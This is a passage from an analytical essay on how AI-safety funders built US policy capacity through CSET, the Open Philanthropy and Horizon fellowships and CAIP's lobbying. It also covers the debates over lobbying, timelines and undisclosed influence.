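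He thought it unlikely that all of this would hold at once, so he expected the median person in AI policy to have little social impact. He recommended the career for its expected value, the same reasoning Karnofsky applied to grants that would probably fail. The 2019 summary described "a chance" of having little impact, which the 2023 revision changed to "a significant chance".

Some of these conditions depend on the person, while others depend on the world and are the same for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the conditions about AI's stakes, the right degree of difficulty and the existence of critical junctures each have an independent 50 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all three hold is then one in eight. Recruiting more people makes it more likely that one of them has the right job and knowledge, but it doesn't change that one-in-eight chance, so 200 careers are much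 less diversified than they look. A foundation can put some of its money into other causes, but each of the 200 people has only one career.

Elections link the outcomes too. If 20 people are political appointees from the same party, and that party has an even chance of holding the White House when the decision comes, the average number in office is ten, but the actual number is either 20 or none. If each person's chance were independent, the risk of having nobody in office would be about one in a million. Dividing the group equally between the parties would guarantee ten, if enough of them had genuine ties to each party. Career officials avoid the problem, but they must follow the direction the new appointees set.

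### Time to train, and time left

The plan also depended on AI developing slowly enough for people to become senior in time. A footnote in the article cites a median expert estimate that the full automation of all human jobs was 122 years away. Governments would face important decisions long before then, but such a long timeline could make a slow rise to seniority seem reasonable. The article recommends a three-year law degree if it is from somewhere like Yale or Harvard. A student who began one in autumn 2019 would have finished in mid-2022, a few months before the chip controls and the release of ChatGPT.

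Some people gained influence faster by entering government from outside. Matheny went from running CSET to senior roles in the Biden White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Dean Ball, whom the policy newsletter and podcast Statecraft interviewed, spent only a few months in the second Trump administration and was the organising author of its AI Action Plan, a roadmap for federal policy. His case suggests that influence doesn't require a long rise through the civil service, though his reputation may have helped, since he was already well known to people who followed AI policy. The journalist Ezra Klein put more weight on time, telling 80,000 Hours that he thought experts needed to move to Washington and spend years building relationships there.

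80,000 Hours gave more urgent advice in its November 2025 guide. The guide says readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years should probably take AI-focused jobs earlier. It advises them to prefer short or part-time master's degrees to law degrees and PhDs, and to consider jobs in Congress. A PhD can take more than six years, and 80,000 Hours generally thinks it is not worth the time for a policy career. The guide also recommends state governments, where technical staff are few and one capable person can matter more, and it discusses both advocacy groups that lobby and think tanks that do research.

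In a footnote to the guide, 80,000 Hours said that building some career capital was often still worthwhile unless a person was highly confident that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) was fairly likely by 2027 or sooner. It added that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful.

80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, a newsletter post from February 2026, repeats the warning against long qualifications but still advises people to put career capital ahead of specialisation. The two can conflict. A new congressional intern may spend much of the day answering phones, and promotion in Congress, though fast, still takes two or three years. If the decisive vote is three years away, the intern will have almost no time to use what they have learned.

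In its current career review, 80,000 Hours gives a different reason for joining the government, which is that putting policy into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of good ideas. In 2019, the shortage of good ideas had been a large part of the case for expertise. The review's example is the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018. These mainly addressed prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl was driving the rise in deaths, which continued through 2022. AI may likewise change faster than the rules, so somebody has to keep the rules useful after they pass.

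The review also suggests working on an election campaign, because a candidate who wins may offer the person a job in Congress. Like a donation, this ties a person to one party. Someone with 20 years to prepare would have good reason to put off choosing a party, but someone who expects the main decisions within five years may accept that tie to enter government sooner.

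## How the think tanks, academic centres and fellowships were built

Someone who took 80,000 Hours' advice in 2019 still needed an employer. Government offices seldom hired engineers who had never worked in policy, and think tanks considered them risky hires. Open Philanthropy and the people it funded responded by founding a new employer and paying the salaries of people who joined existing ones.

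### CSET's staff and methods

CSET was by far the largest of these projects. The 2019 grant alone gave it an average of $11 million a year for its first five years.

CSET's founders chose to reach government through national security, and Matheny hired people whom officials in that field would see as peers. According to Open Philanthropy, Dewey Murdick had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security, and William Hannas had been the main China science analyst in the CIA's open-source branch. Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET. Open Philanthropy also asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about Matheny in confidence, and concluded that they respected him.

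This choice of field made sense for a funder worried about catastrophe. A Pentagon official with no interest in the far future might still want to know what China's army was buying, and might then listen to the same analysts about accidents. The drawback is that the analysts have to spend much of their time on questions the official already cares about.

In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) named four priorities for the coming year: the American and Chinese technology industries, responsible use of AI in national security, a data project on scientific research called ATLAS, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. The work on advanced AI comes closest to Open Philanthropy's reason for founding CSET, and the work on national security is also relevant to it. A think tank with no interest in longtermism could have chosen the other two.

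Much of the research relies on public documents that few people in Washington can read or have time to collect. For a report in September 2025, CSET's analysts examined nearly 3,000 contract awards to see who supplied AI to China's army, and found newer vendors alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on the report. CSET then organised a conference partly around it, and the chairman of the House committee on China gave the keynote. CSET says the report also informed congressional oversight of chip exports, a subject the centre had published on since its early years.

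This kind of work needs an unusual mix of staff. CSET's *Our Team* page listed 49 people in July 2026, not counting affiliates and non-resident fellows. Eleven worked in data science or software, and CSET also employed a translation manager.

The strategy also needs a patient funder. When CSET announced more money from Open Philanthropy in 2021, Murdick, by then its director, said the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. He was praising his own funder, but that freedom matters a good deal when researchers are preparing for decisions that officials have not yet started to think about. RAND's contracts with federal agencies give the agencies more say over the research questions.

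By then, CSET had grown to more than 50 full-time staff and published more than 120 reports. Former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress, and some current staff were on fellowships in government.

### Matheny's departure

In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. According to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021, while he was still in charge. He left for the Biden White House later that year. In August Open Philanthropy recommended a further $38.92 million over three years. CSET put the increase at $42 million, and neither organization explained the difference. With either figure, the total for 2019 to 2025 exceeds $100 million.

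Open Philanthropy did not mention the change of director when it described the August grant. It may have reconsidered its support in private and been satisfied. In 2019 it was relying heavily on one man's reputation, but by 2021 it could judge CSET by its reports, and Murdick had been there from the start. Still, an outsider couldn't tell whether Open Philanthropy had thought hard and decided to continue or had simply grown attached to an expensive project.

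The condition was also slightly odd, because CSET existed partly to prepare people for important government posts. Its director had just left to take one, which for that purpose was about the best result the funder could have hoped for.

Murdick ran CSET until September 2025, when Toner replaced him on an interim basis, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She is now executive director. CSET has therefore survived two changes of leader, something Open Philanthropy did not feel able to assume in 2019.

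### What the university centres supplied

The academic centres worked less closely with officials. They included GovAI, then at Oxford, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. People could learn AI governance there before most governments would hire anyone for that knowledge. This fits Dafoe's view that most of the value of such research comes from training people.

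Toner, for example, lived in Beijing between her jobs at Open Philanthropy and CSET, and studied China's AI industry as an affiliate of GovAI. She now runs a think tank whose specialities include that industry. Di Cooke held a research fellowship at GovAI and worked on the Cambridge centre's AI team. In 2022 she joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as one of the first 15 people on a fellowship that Open Philanthropy had set up.

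Open Philanthropy published short biographies of all 15 fellows. Three of them, including Cooke, had worked or studied at Oxford or Cambridge, and all three went to think tanks rather than government offices. The fellowship could not sponsor visas, and non-US citizens could be ineligible for posts that required a security clearance. Such rules limit how many people a foreign university can send straight into the US government. Most of the class came from American universities, federal contractors and non-profits, so the British centres were at most a minor source of recruits for this programme.

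### The first fellowships

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, had for decades paid scientists' salaries while they worked in government offices. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows* describes a newer scheme, founded in 2015, which places technologists in Congress.

Congressional offices wanted more fellows than the programmes could supply. Open Philanthropy reported that TechCongress received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and that 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019. The fellows came with outside funding, so these figures don't show that the offices would have paid for them.

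Remco Zwetsloot noticed the same gap while recruiting staff for CSET, which he helped launch. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that technical people with no policy experience were "really risky" to hire, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He thought this was a loss to government, and he knew of very few programmes where technical people could learn about policy. Open Philanthropy agreed to house a trial programme, which he ran.

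In their announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the organisers said they wanted to enlarge the community of people working where US policy overlapped with the funder's longtermist concerns. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, they said they were particularly excited to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, and named this as a difference from TechCongress and AAAS.

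The 15 fellows began their placements in 2022. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. Five of the 15 worked on biosecurity rather than AI. Three fellows worked on AI inside the government: one at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one in Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one with a Senate subcommittee. Open Philanthropy spent $2.87 million on the class, or about $191,000 per fellow, including the cost of running the programme.

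Much of the fellows' work had little to do with catastrophic risk. One fellow joined a think-tank project on equity in public technology. When the Chronicle asked Zwetsloot for highlights of the first year, he chose a fellow who had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. This work should reassure critics who suspect the funder of directing the fellows, but it may disappoint donors who paid for work on AI risk.

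Zwetsloot had always planned to turn the trial into a separate charity, and it became Horizon in 2022 with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. The funder no longer runs its own fellowship, according to Coefficient Giving's *Technology Policy Fellowship*.

### One placement, step by step

Horizon is now choosing the fellows who will start work in summer 2027. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a copy of Horizon's call for applications, describes the process.

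Horizon's applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience, but successful applicants can generally show that they know a technology well. They apply to work in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank, although junior fellows may go only to think tanks. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon plans to make most of its offers by the end of November.

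Training runs part-time and online from January to March, so that fellows can keep their jobs, and ends with a weekend in Washington. Fellows learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo or analyse a policy. In 2022 most fellows trained for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, or about 56 hours plus the weekend. That is enough time to learn how an office works, but not much time to change what somebody believes about AI. If Horizon's fellows share an outlook, it probably comes from who applies and who gets in.

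In April and May, the fellows approach the offices they would like to join. Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews, but the hosts decide whom to accept. Most fellows can choose between several offers. Under the 2022 rules, fellows on the think-tank and executive tracks had two months to find a host, and anyone who didn't find one left the programme.

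Horizon then pays junior fellows for an initial six months and everyone else for 12, with the chance of a second term. The base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a new grade. Everyone also gets $17,000 towards benefits. Pay for the middle grade has risen by 24 per cent in three years, from $105,000 in 2023, and was $113,000 in the call that Opportunity Desk (2025) reposted. Zwetsloot warned in 2023 against paying so much that the programme attracted people who would not later work for a government salary. The new senior grade increases that risk, though Horizon may be unable to recruit experienced managers for less.

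Horizon's funders are harder to identify. fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors, reports that Horizon takes no government or corporate money. The two largest grants listed for 2024 in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, are $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a person gives money to a sponsoring charity and later recommends where to send it, so the listing doesn't show who originally gave the money.

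During the placement, the host organisation supervises and directs all of the fellow's work, while Horizon checks in occasionally to offer career advice. A fellow in a senator's office works on whatever the senator's staff want, and a donor to Horizon has no authority to ask that fellow for an amendment. Donors have more influence earlier, when Horizon chooses which technologies to cover and which people to select. Press critics of the fellows' funding have objected to this kind of influence.

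Zwetsloot said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from anyone who appears to be supporting the fellowship in order to influence specific policy outcomes. That rule would exclude a donor who wanted fellows to work for a licensing law, but not one who merely expected people worried about AI to favour such laws once they were in office.

Zwetsloot described no formal safeguard for fellows who come from AI companies, only how Horizon chose people. He said some former employees were quite critical of the companies, and that Horizon looked for humble people with a variety of perspectives. The issue had already come up in a mild form in the 2022 class, when one fellow went from the chip company Nvidia to Heinrich's office, where he supported the Senate's AI caucus.

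Most fellows stay in the field afterwards. By Horizon's own count, over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. It also reports that nearly 100 per cent of its fellows find a host, compared with the 100 per cent it claimed in 2025.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* is an outside assessment by a charity that recommends Horizon to donors. When Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge reported that all of them had found hosts and that everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service. It also interviewed fellows and people who worked in US policy. The fellows said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

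That caution still seems right. People who apply for a policy fellowship mostly want a career in policy, and those who are selected would often have found another way in. We therefore can't infer from a 90 per cent retention rate how many of them are there because of Horizon. A better test would be to see how many of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also ended up in policy. The 90 per cent figure also includes jobs at think tanks, so the share working for the government may be lower.

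Horizon now has more than 100 fellows and alumni, although some of them work on biotechnology. That is about half of the 200 entrants Bowerman thought the field needed.

### The network in 2026

CSET is about the same size as in 2021, but its finances look different. On its list of 2025 donors, the only ones who gave $1 million or more are Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Nvidia and Richard Danzig, whose report had helped shape the case for founding CSET, are among the smallest donors, at under $15,000 each. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is on the list. This doesn't show that the funder has withdrawn, because the list covers only gifts made in 2025 and the earlier grants were meant to last until about then.

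CSET's analysts sometimes take sides on legislation. In 2025 three of them argued in The Hill, a political newspaper, that a moratorium on state AI laws would stifle American innovation and could endanger national security.

GovAI now rejects most applicants to its fellowships. Horizon now helps fund the schemes on which Open Philanthropy modelled its fellowship. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, as well as $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, according to Impala's charity database profile, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. These programmes are therefore less independent of one another than their separate names suggest, and a loss of confidence among Horizon's donors could affect several of them at once.

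Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellowships were too small to meet the need and that the government had to have this expertise permanently on its own staff. Fellowships are also slow, and someone who applied to Horizon in August 2026 will usually start work the following summer. Horizon has added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship that places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

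## The case for lobbying and public advocacy

Unlike Horizon, which turns down donors who want particular policy outcomes, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched in June 2023 to lobby Congress for binding safety laws. It ran out of money two years later. As it was closing, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), seven posts arguing that people who feared a catastrophe from AI had funded too much research and too little lobbying. He was appealing for donations, so he had a stake in the conclusion, but he set out his reasoning and numbers in unusual detail.

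### Incentives and orphaned ideas

Green-Lowe starts from the incentives of AI companies. A company that releases an advanced model early keeps most of the profit and prestige, while the public bears most of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. Executives may understand the danger and still release the model, because they expect a rival to do so if they don't. A law that requires an audit, or makes the company pay for the damage, changes those incentives in a way that another paper about the danger does not.

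Green-Lowe doubts that anything weaker than a federal statute would be enough. A voluntary standard fails if even one company ignores it, a president can cancel a predecessor's order, and the federal government can override state laws. He argues that Congress is the only institution that can overrule companies worth billions and make decisions that last.

Supporters of capacity-building thought officials' main problem was a lack of knowledge, and some of Green-Lowe's own experience supports that view. In December 2024, staff in at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a member's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Green-Lowe concluded that more people should be visiting congressional offices, because explaining a data centre takes no advanced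 research. A supporter of fellowships could reply that the same offices needed a well-informed person on their staff.

He next argues that good proposals need people to get them enacted. He ranks work by its distance from a change in the companies' incentives. Legislators who pass a law change those incentives directly. An advocate who persuades them is one step away, and the person who drafts the bill is two. A paper that proposes a new policy, or criticises someone else's, is three steps away, and a general survey of AI risks is at least four. Work at each distance helps only if somebody does the work one step closer. Researchers can make an excellent case for monitoring who uses large amounts of compute (the chips and computing power that AI needs), but nothing happens if nobody writes the bill and takes it to Congress. He calls such proposals "orphaned" and lists them in one of his posts.

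Green-Lowe therefore compares staffing in AI governance to staffing a building site with only two workers. If one of them spends all day surveying, hardly any houses get built. A full-time surveyor is well worth having on a site with 1,000 workers, because he makes all the others a little more productive.

The comparison works only if research is mainly useful for helping advocates. Dafoe thought most of the value of research lay in the people it trained, and an agency can use a good study of chip exports without a lobbyist to deliver it. Green-Lowe's ranking also puts government work closest to the goal, and a fellow who drafts amendments in a senator's office is at least as close as a lobbyist who visits the office. The ranking is therefore a better argument against abstract papers than against placement fellowships.

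### Three researchers for every advocate

To show how lopsided the field was, Green-Lowe counted the people working on US AI governance and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. He sorted them by job title, using the websites of the relevant organisations and some LinkedIn profiles. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or public engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, technical AI researchers, most professors, and organisations that mainly recruit people or raise money.

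Several of these choices affect the ratio, so the table shows it under different assumptions. The calculations use his figures for the British groups (GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center for Long-Term Risk) and CSET, with its staff of 49, as an example of a large think tank.

| Assumption | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
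| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, half as effectively | 182.3 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
| CAIP's own ten staff, whom he left out, count as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| 64 researchers at three British groups count too | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| 49 think-tank researchers count as advocates instead | 153.5 | 104.75 | 1.5 |

The last row matters most because it depends on where one draws the line between research and advocacy. CSET's analysts publish studies, but they also speak to congressional staff and sometimes take sides on legislation. A count by job title treats all of this as research. To make the two groups equal, one would have to reclassify about 73 researchers, more than a third of the total, as advocates. That seems too many to have been mislabelled, so researchers probably did outnumber advocates, though perhaps by less than three to one.

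Green-Lowe did not publish the list, because some of the groups on it prefer to keep a low profile. He offered to show it privately to people with a good reason to ask, but readers of the series cannot check how he classified anyone. He also left out government employees and recruiting organisations, which excluded Horizon and most of its fellows, who were central to the strategy he was criticising.

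Tristan Williams, who worked on CAIP's policy team, wrote an account of its closure that influenced *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors*, a guide for people who want to fund lobbying. He thought a ratio of five researchers to one advocate was more realistic. He also estimated that direct advocacy received about 2.5 per cent of AI safety spending, or roughly $20 million of $800 million a year. He gave a range of 1 to 15 per cent, and much of the giving is private, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess.

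### Short timelines and missing voters

Capacity-building works slowly, so anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has reason to prefer something faster. The donor Michael Dickens reached this view in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. He thought it disturbingly likely that researchers would fail to make superintelligent AI safe before it arrived, and he was most optimistic about advocacy for rules to slow or pause its development. For much the same reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, announced in early 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first, after two decades of mainly technical research. It set out to persuade governments to halt the most advanced AI development worldwide.

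Green-Lowe grants that the field needed abstract research when it was new, but thinks it had done enough by 2025. Even Muehlhauser, who found little agreement in 2021 about what to ask for, had named some policies he tentatively favoured by 2023. Green-Lowe considers "tentatively" too weak. In his view, we don't need to know when superintelligence will arrive, or which rule is best, to be confident that a company should get a second opinion before it releases a billion-dollar model. This is a good reply to someone who opposes every early request. It is less convincing as a case for the larger parts of CAIP's programme, such as a new office with the power to block releases, because a badly run office could do real damage.

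Short timelines are also a problem for lobbyists. Green-Lowe admits that Congress may do nothing about a subject for years, however skilful the advocates are. CAIP therefore wanted congressional staff to know its proposals and take them seriously before a disaster or a mass movement made Congress willing to act. This is close to the theory of policy windows that Open Philanthropy relied on, but the two sides disagree about what to prepare before a window opens. Green-Lowe believes that one opened in spring 2023, when warnings about AI alarmed Congress, and that the movement wasted it because it had neither a concrete bill nor a network of advocates to support one.

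Voters are the other part of the argument. Members of Congress want laws that are popular as well as sound, and their staff often asked CAIP what other groups thought of its proposals. An expert who has quietly advised an office for years may be able to explain a policy well but not show who supports it. One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal for money complained that AI safety groups keep quiet to gain access to influential people, then find that nobody will listen at the pivotal moment.

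Green-Lowe adds that a group that passes itself off as an ordinary national security think tank gives politicians no special reason to call on it during an AI emergency. CSET's record suggests otherwise, since its mainstream work on China's army got the attention of a House committee chairman.

Advocates disagree about how much to ask for. According to Green-Lowe, when CAIP's staff raised a ban or pause with congressional offices, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but when they raised mandatory audits, they were invited back. He guessed that a moratorium would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. A group that wants to build such a movement has to say alarming things in public, and lobbyists may object because this could make congressional offices less willing to meet them again.

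### What CAIP did with its two years

CAIP was a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby without the limits that apply to charities. None of the four volunteers who launched it had any political experience. Much of that team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023. Green-Lowe, whom CAIP had hired to write legislation, also took over management. CAIP reached its full size of ten only in January 2025.

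Its main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, published in April 2024. Private auditors would examine the most advanced AI systems, and a small federal office could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. The largest data centres would have to check who their customers were, and wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised chips in a quarter. Officials would gain limited emergency powers, and groups harmed by an AI disaster could sue if they had lost at least $1 billion. A version from April 2025 relied more on the auditors and less on the bureaucracy, to make it easier for Republicans to support.

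Green-Lowe reported that by May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events, and appeared in 46 press and broadcast stories. He also said that it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. But Congress has 535 members, and 406 meetings over two years is about 51 a quarter. Even if nearly all the meetings took place in the second year, CAIP could have met only about 100 offices each quarter. The claim can be true only if he meant a fairly small group of key staff.

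Meetings are easier to count than results. Green-Lowe said that three senior members accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power. He would not name them because that would break Washington norms, and none of the bills passed. Some smaller claims can be checked publicly. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as supporting the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. Green-Lowe saw this as a sign of how few advocates the field had, and said that members who see no endorsements assume experts don't care.

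Green-Lowe also credited CAIP with making press coverage of AI safety groups friendlier. Williams made the same claim, but he noted that a reader of his draft had suggested another explanation, that journalists had noticed the industry's greater influence and turned their attention to it. When asked whether the work had made a difference, Williams said nobody really knew.

Williams acknowledged that CAIP hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two of the founding team left early. One person who left had come to doubt that Congress would pass significant legislation in the next few years. Williams also said that nobody he consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good, though critics may not have volunteered that opinion to a former employee.

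### Why the money stopped

In 2024 several donors gave the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) six-figure sums after a single half-hour call, and Green-Lowe found hiring harder than raising money for salaries. He expanded CAIP's budget to about $1.6 million a year, roughly a seventh of what CSET received each year from its first grant. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several other funders turned it down, and by May it had about $150,000 left, enough for one more month. It stopped most of its work in June. CAIP says it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to start again.

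Green-Lowe published the email in which Open Philanthropy declined to fund CAIP, and it gives some evidence that the funder objected to lobbying in general and some that it objected only to CAIP. The funder said it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, partly because of their tax treatment and the sensitivities involved. But it also doubted CAIP's political skill, thought its lobbying record too weak, and said that several other advocacy groups were doing great work. Open Philanthropy had given large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, including its lobbying arm, according to *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors*, which a funder opposed to lobbying in principle would not have done. Other funders came closer to rejecting lobbying itself. A manager at one fund, who had worked at CAIP, told Green-Lowe that he found political advocacy as a whole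 unpromising.

Green-Lowe believes that funders relied far too heavily on one early team member's loss of interest, which he attributes mostly to private reasons. He says donors told him that other groups were more cost-effective, but would not say what they thought those groups achieved more cheaply. One commenter on his appeal suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down, though he wasn't confident and noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, had supported CAIP. Another warned of adverse selection, arguing that when every large funder has declined to support a group, there is often a good reason that the people who know it rarely want to publish. Dickens gave $10,000 after considering such doubts.

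CAIP's closure shows that the group failed to persuade the main funders, but it is weak evidence about lobbying in general. Few people would conclude that research is useless if a think tank failed in the same way.

### Whether lobbying can backfire

Critics of lobbying fear that a campaign could harm its own cause as well as waste money. One danger is that voters come to associate AI safety with one party, and the other party then rejects it regardless of its merits. Green-Lowe takes this risk seriously but considers it manageable. He would insist on sponsors from both parties, hire people from both, and give each advocate about four hours of training in avoiding partisan language.

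Four hours seems optimistic, but quiet advice to officials may also make an issue partisan. In a discussion of the series, one reader argued that advocates had turned Republicans against AI safety by taking technocratic proposals to the Biden administration, which began to carry them out. Green-Lowe thought Republican opposition was weaker than that, but agreed that it had been careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported. Both were relying on personal impressions.

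Another fear is that lobbyists will win a bad law and be unable to remove it. Green-Lowe chose Congress because it rarely repeals its own laws, but this also makes a mistake there more serious. To address this, CAIP's bill let officials change its technical thresholds as AI developed. Williams suggested adding an expiry date. Both would help, but companies could also lobby the officials to weaken the thresholds, and an expiry date would end the law even if it was a good one.

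Clumsy advocates may also use up the attention that better ones need. Green-Lowe estimated that an ordinary congressional staffer, who handles many subjects, has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, a single bad meeting could use up all of that time. Williams replied that a good event makes an office more interested, so the next group can get a meeting more easily. Because this depends on the quality of the event, funders have a reason to be choosy about whom they send.

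A final objection is that an early campaign could provoke the companies into organising against it. Green-Lowe answers that they had already organised. He counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, most of whom would have had those jobs even without an AI safety campaign. When a reader objected that this was a poor measure of influence, Green-Lowe agreed and said he meant only that 299 people would not all overlook a bill for months. Waiting would therefore not have let a serious law pass unopposed. It might still have given the advocates time to become stronger, though he doubts that anyone gets good at politics without practising it.

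### An early exception in Brussels

The Future of Life Institute was lobbying well before 2023. The European Commission's AI Act, proposed in April 2021, regulated AI by use, such as hiring or policing, with stricter rules for riskier uses. A model that could do many things had no obvious place in this scheme, and that year the institute asked the EU to cover such general-purpose systems as well.

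People could make this request about the law's scope without knowing exactly how to test an advanced model. It therefore avoided much of the uncertainty that held Open Philanthropy back, although extending a law with poor rules to more systems could still do harm.

After a bad start, the draft moved towards what the institute wanted. In late 2021 the Council, which represents the member governments, added a provision that largely exempted general-purpose AI. The Council reversed this during 2022, and in December it adopted a position that would apply some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones. The final Act of 2024 has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

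ChatGPT appeared only six days before the Council adopted its position, so its success cannot explain why governments had taken up the subject a year earlier. But the dates do not show that the institute was responsible. Other groups and some legislators wanted general-purpose systems covered, large technology companies were lobbying to limit their own duties, and the models were improving quickly enough for officials to notice. Crediting the institute would require evidence from inside the negotiations, such as a draft that adopted its wording or an official who explained why the text had changed.

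## The objection that this was undeclared influence

The Future of Life Institute openly told EU policymakers what it wanted. Critics of the fellowships say that a donor who pays for a senator's adviser is also seeking influence, and that the public learns less about it. They therefore reject the contrast between building expertise and lobbying.

Hosts direct the fellows' work, so a donor has less control over a fellow than a client has over a lobbyist. But a fellow who already fears an AI catastrophe doesn't need instructions to raise that concern, so much of the objection depends on how far the choice of fellows shapes the advice.

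### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then leading an inquiry into how Congress should regulate AI. His three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a funded fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans to license AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

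The funder also had ties to the companies. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was once the roommate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another of the company's founders.

Lazzaro described the fellows as part of Silicon Valley's wider effort to sway officials. She noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times what Open Philanthropy granted for that year's fellows. But spending is a poor guide to influence, because a fellow is in the office all day while a lobbyist may get half an hour with it.

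### Whether the funding was hidden

Open Philanthropy did not hide its role in the first class of fellows. The programme was called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, and the funder published a biography of every fellow. Its website also lists the grant, with an award date 21 months before Politico's article.

Some of Horizon's later money is harder to trace. The largest gift Grantable lists for 2022 is $6.45 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy donors. Horizon says it has many donors, but it evidently relied on one in 2023, when Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures was named as the source of $11.8 million, about 99 per cent of the grants listed for that year.

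Critics have a better argument about what the law requires. The table compares the public disclosures of a group registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act with those of a charity that runs a fellowship.

| Information | Registered lobbying group | Charity running a fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Lobbying costs, every quarter | Total spending, once a year |
| Subjects | Issues and specific bills | No requirement |
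| Where the work takes place | House, Senate or agency, but not the individual office | No requirement |
| People | Names of its lobbyists | No list of fellows required |
| Donors | Usually not named, unless they help direct the lobbying | May keep their names from the public |

The rules on donors are therefore fairly similar, but the rules on disclosing the work differ. A group that lobbies for a licensing bill has to name the bill, but a fellow who writes a senator's memo on the same bill need not appear in any public report. The law treats the memo as the office's own work.

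However, the senator will normally know about the arrangement. Senate rules require the supervisor of anyone who works in an office for more than four weeks on outside pay to tell the Ethics Committee who is paying and how much. The office could make up for most of the missing disclosure by publishing the same information on its website.

### The replies about selection and control

Horizon and Open Philanthropy deny that the funder controls the fellows. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the funder until they could set up their own organisation. He denied that the funder had a say in screening, training or placing fellows.

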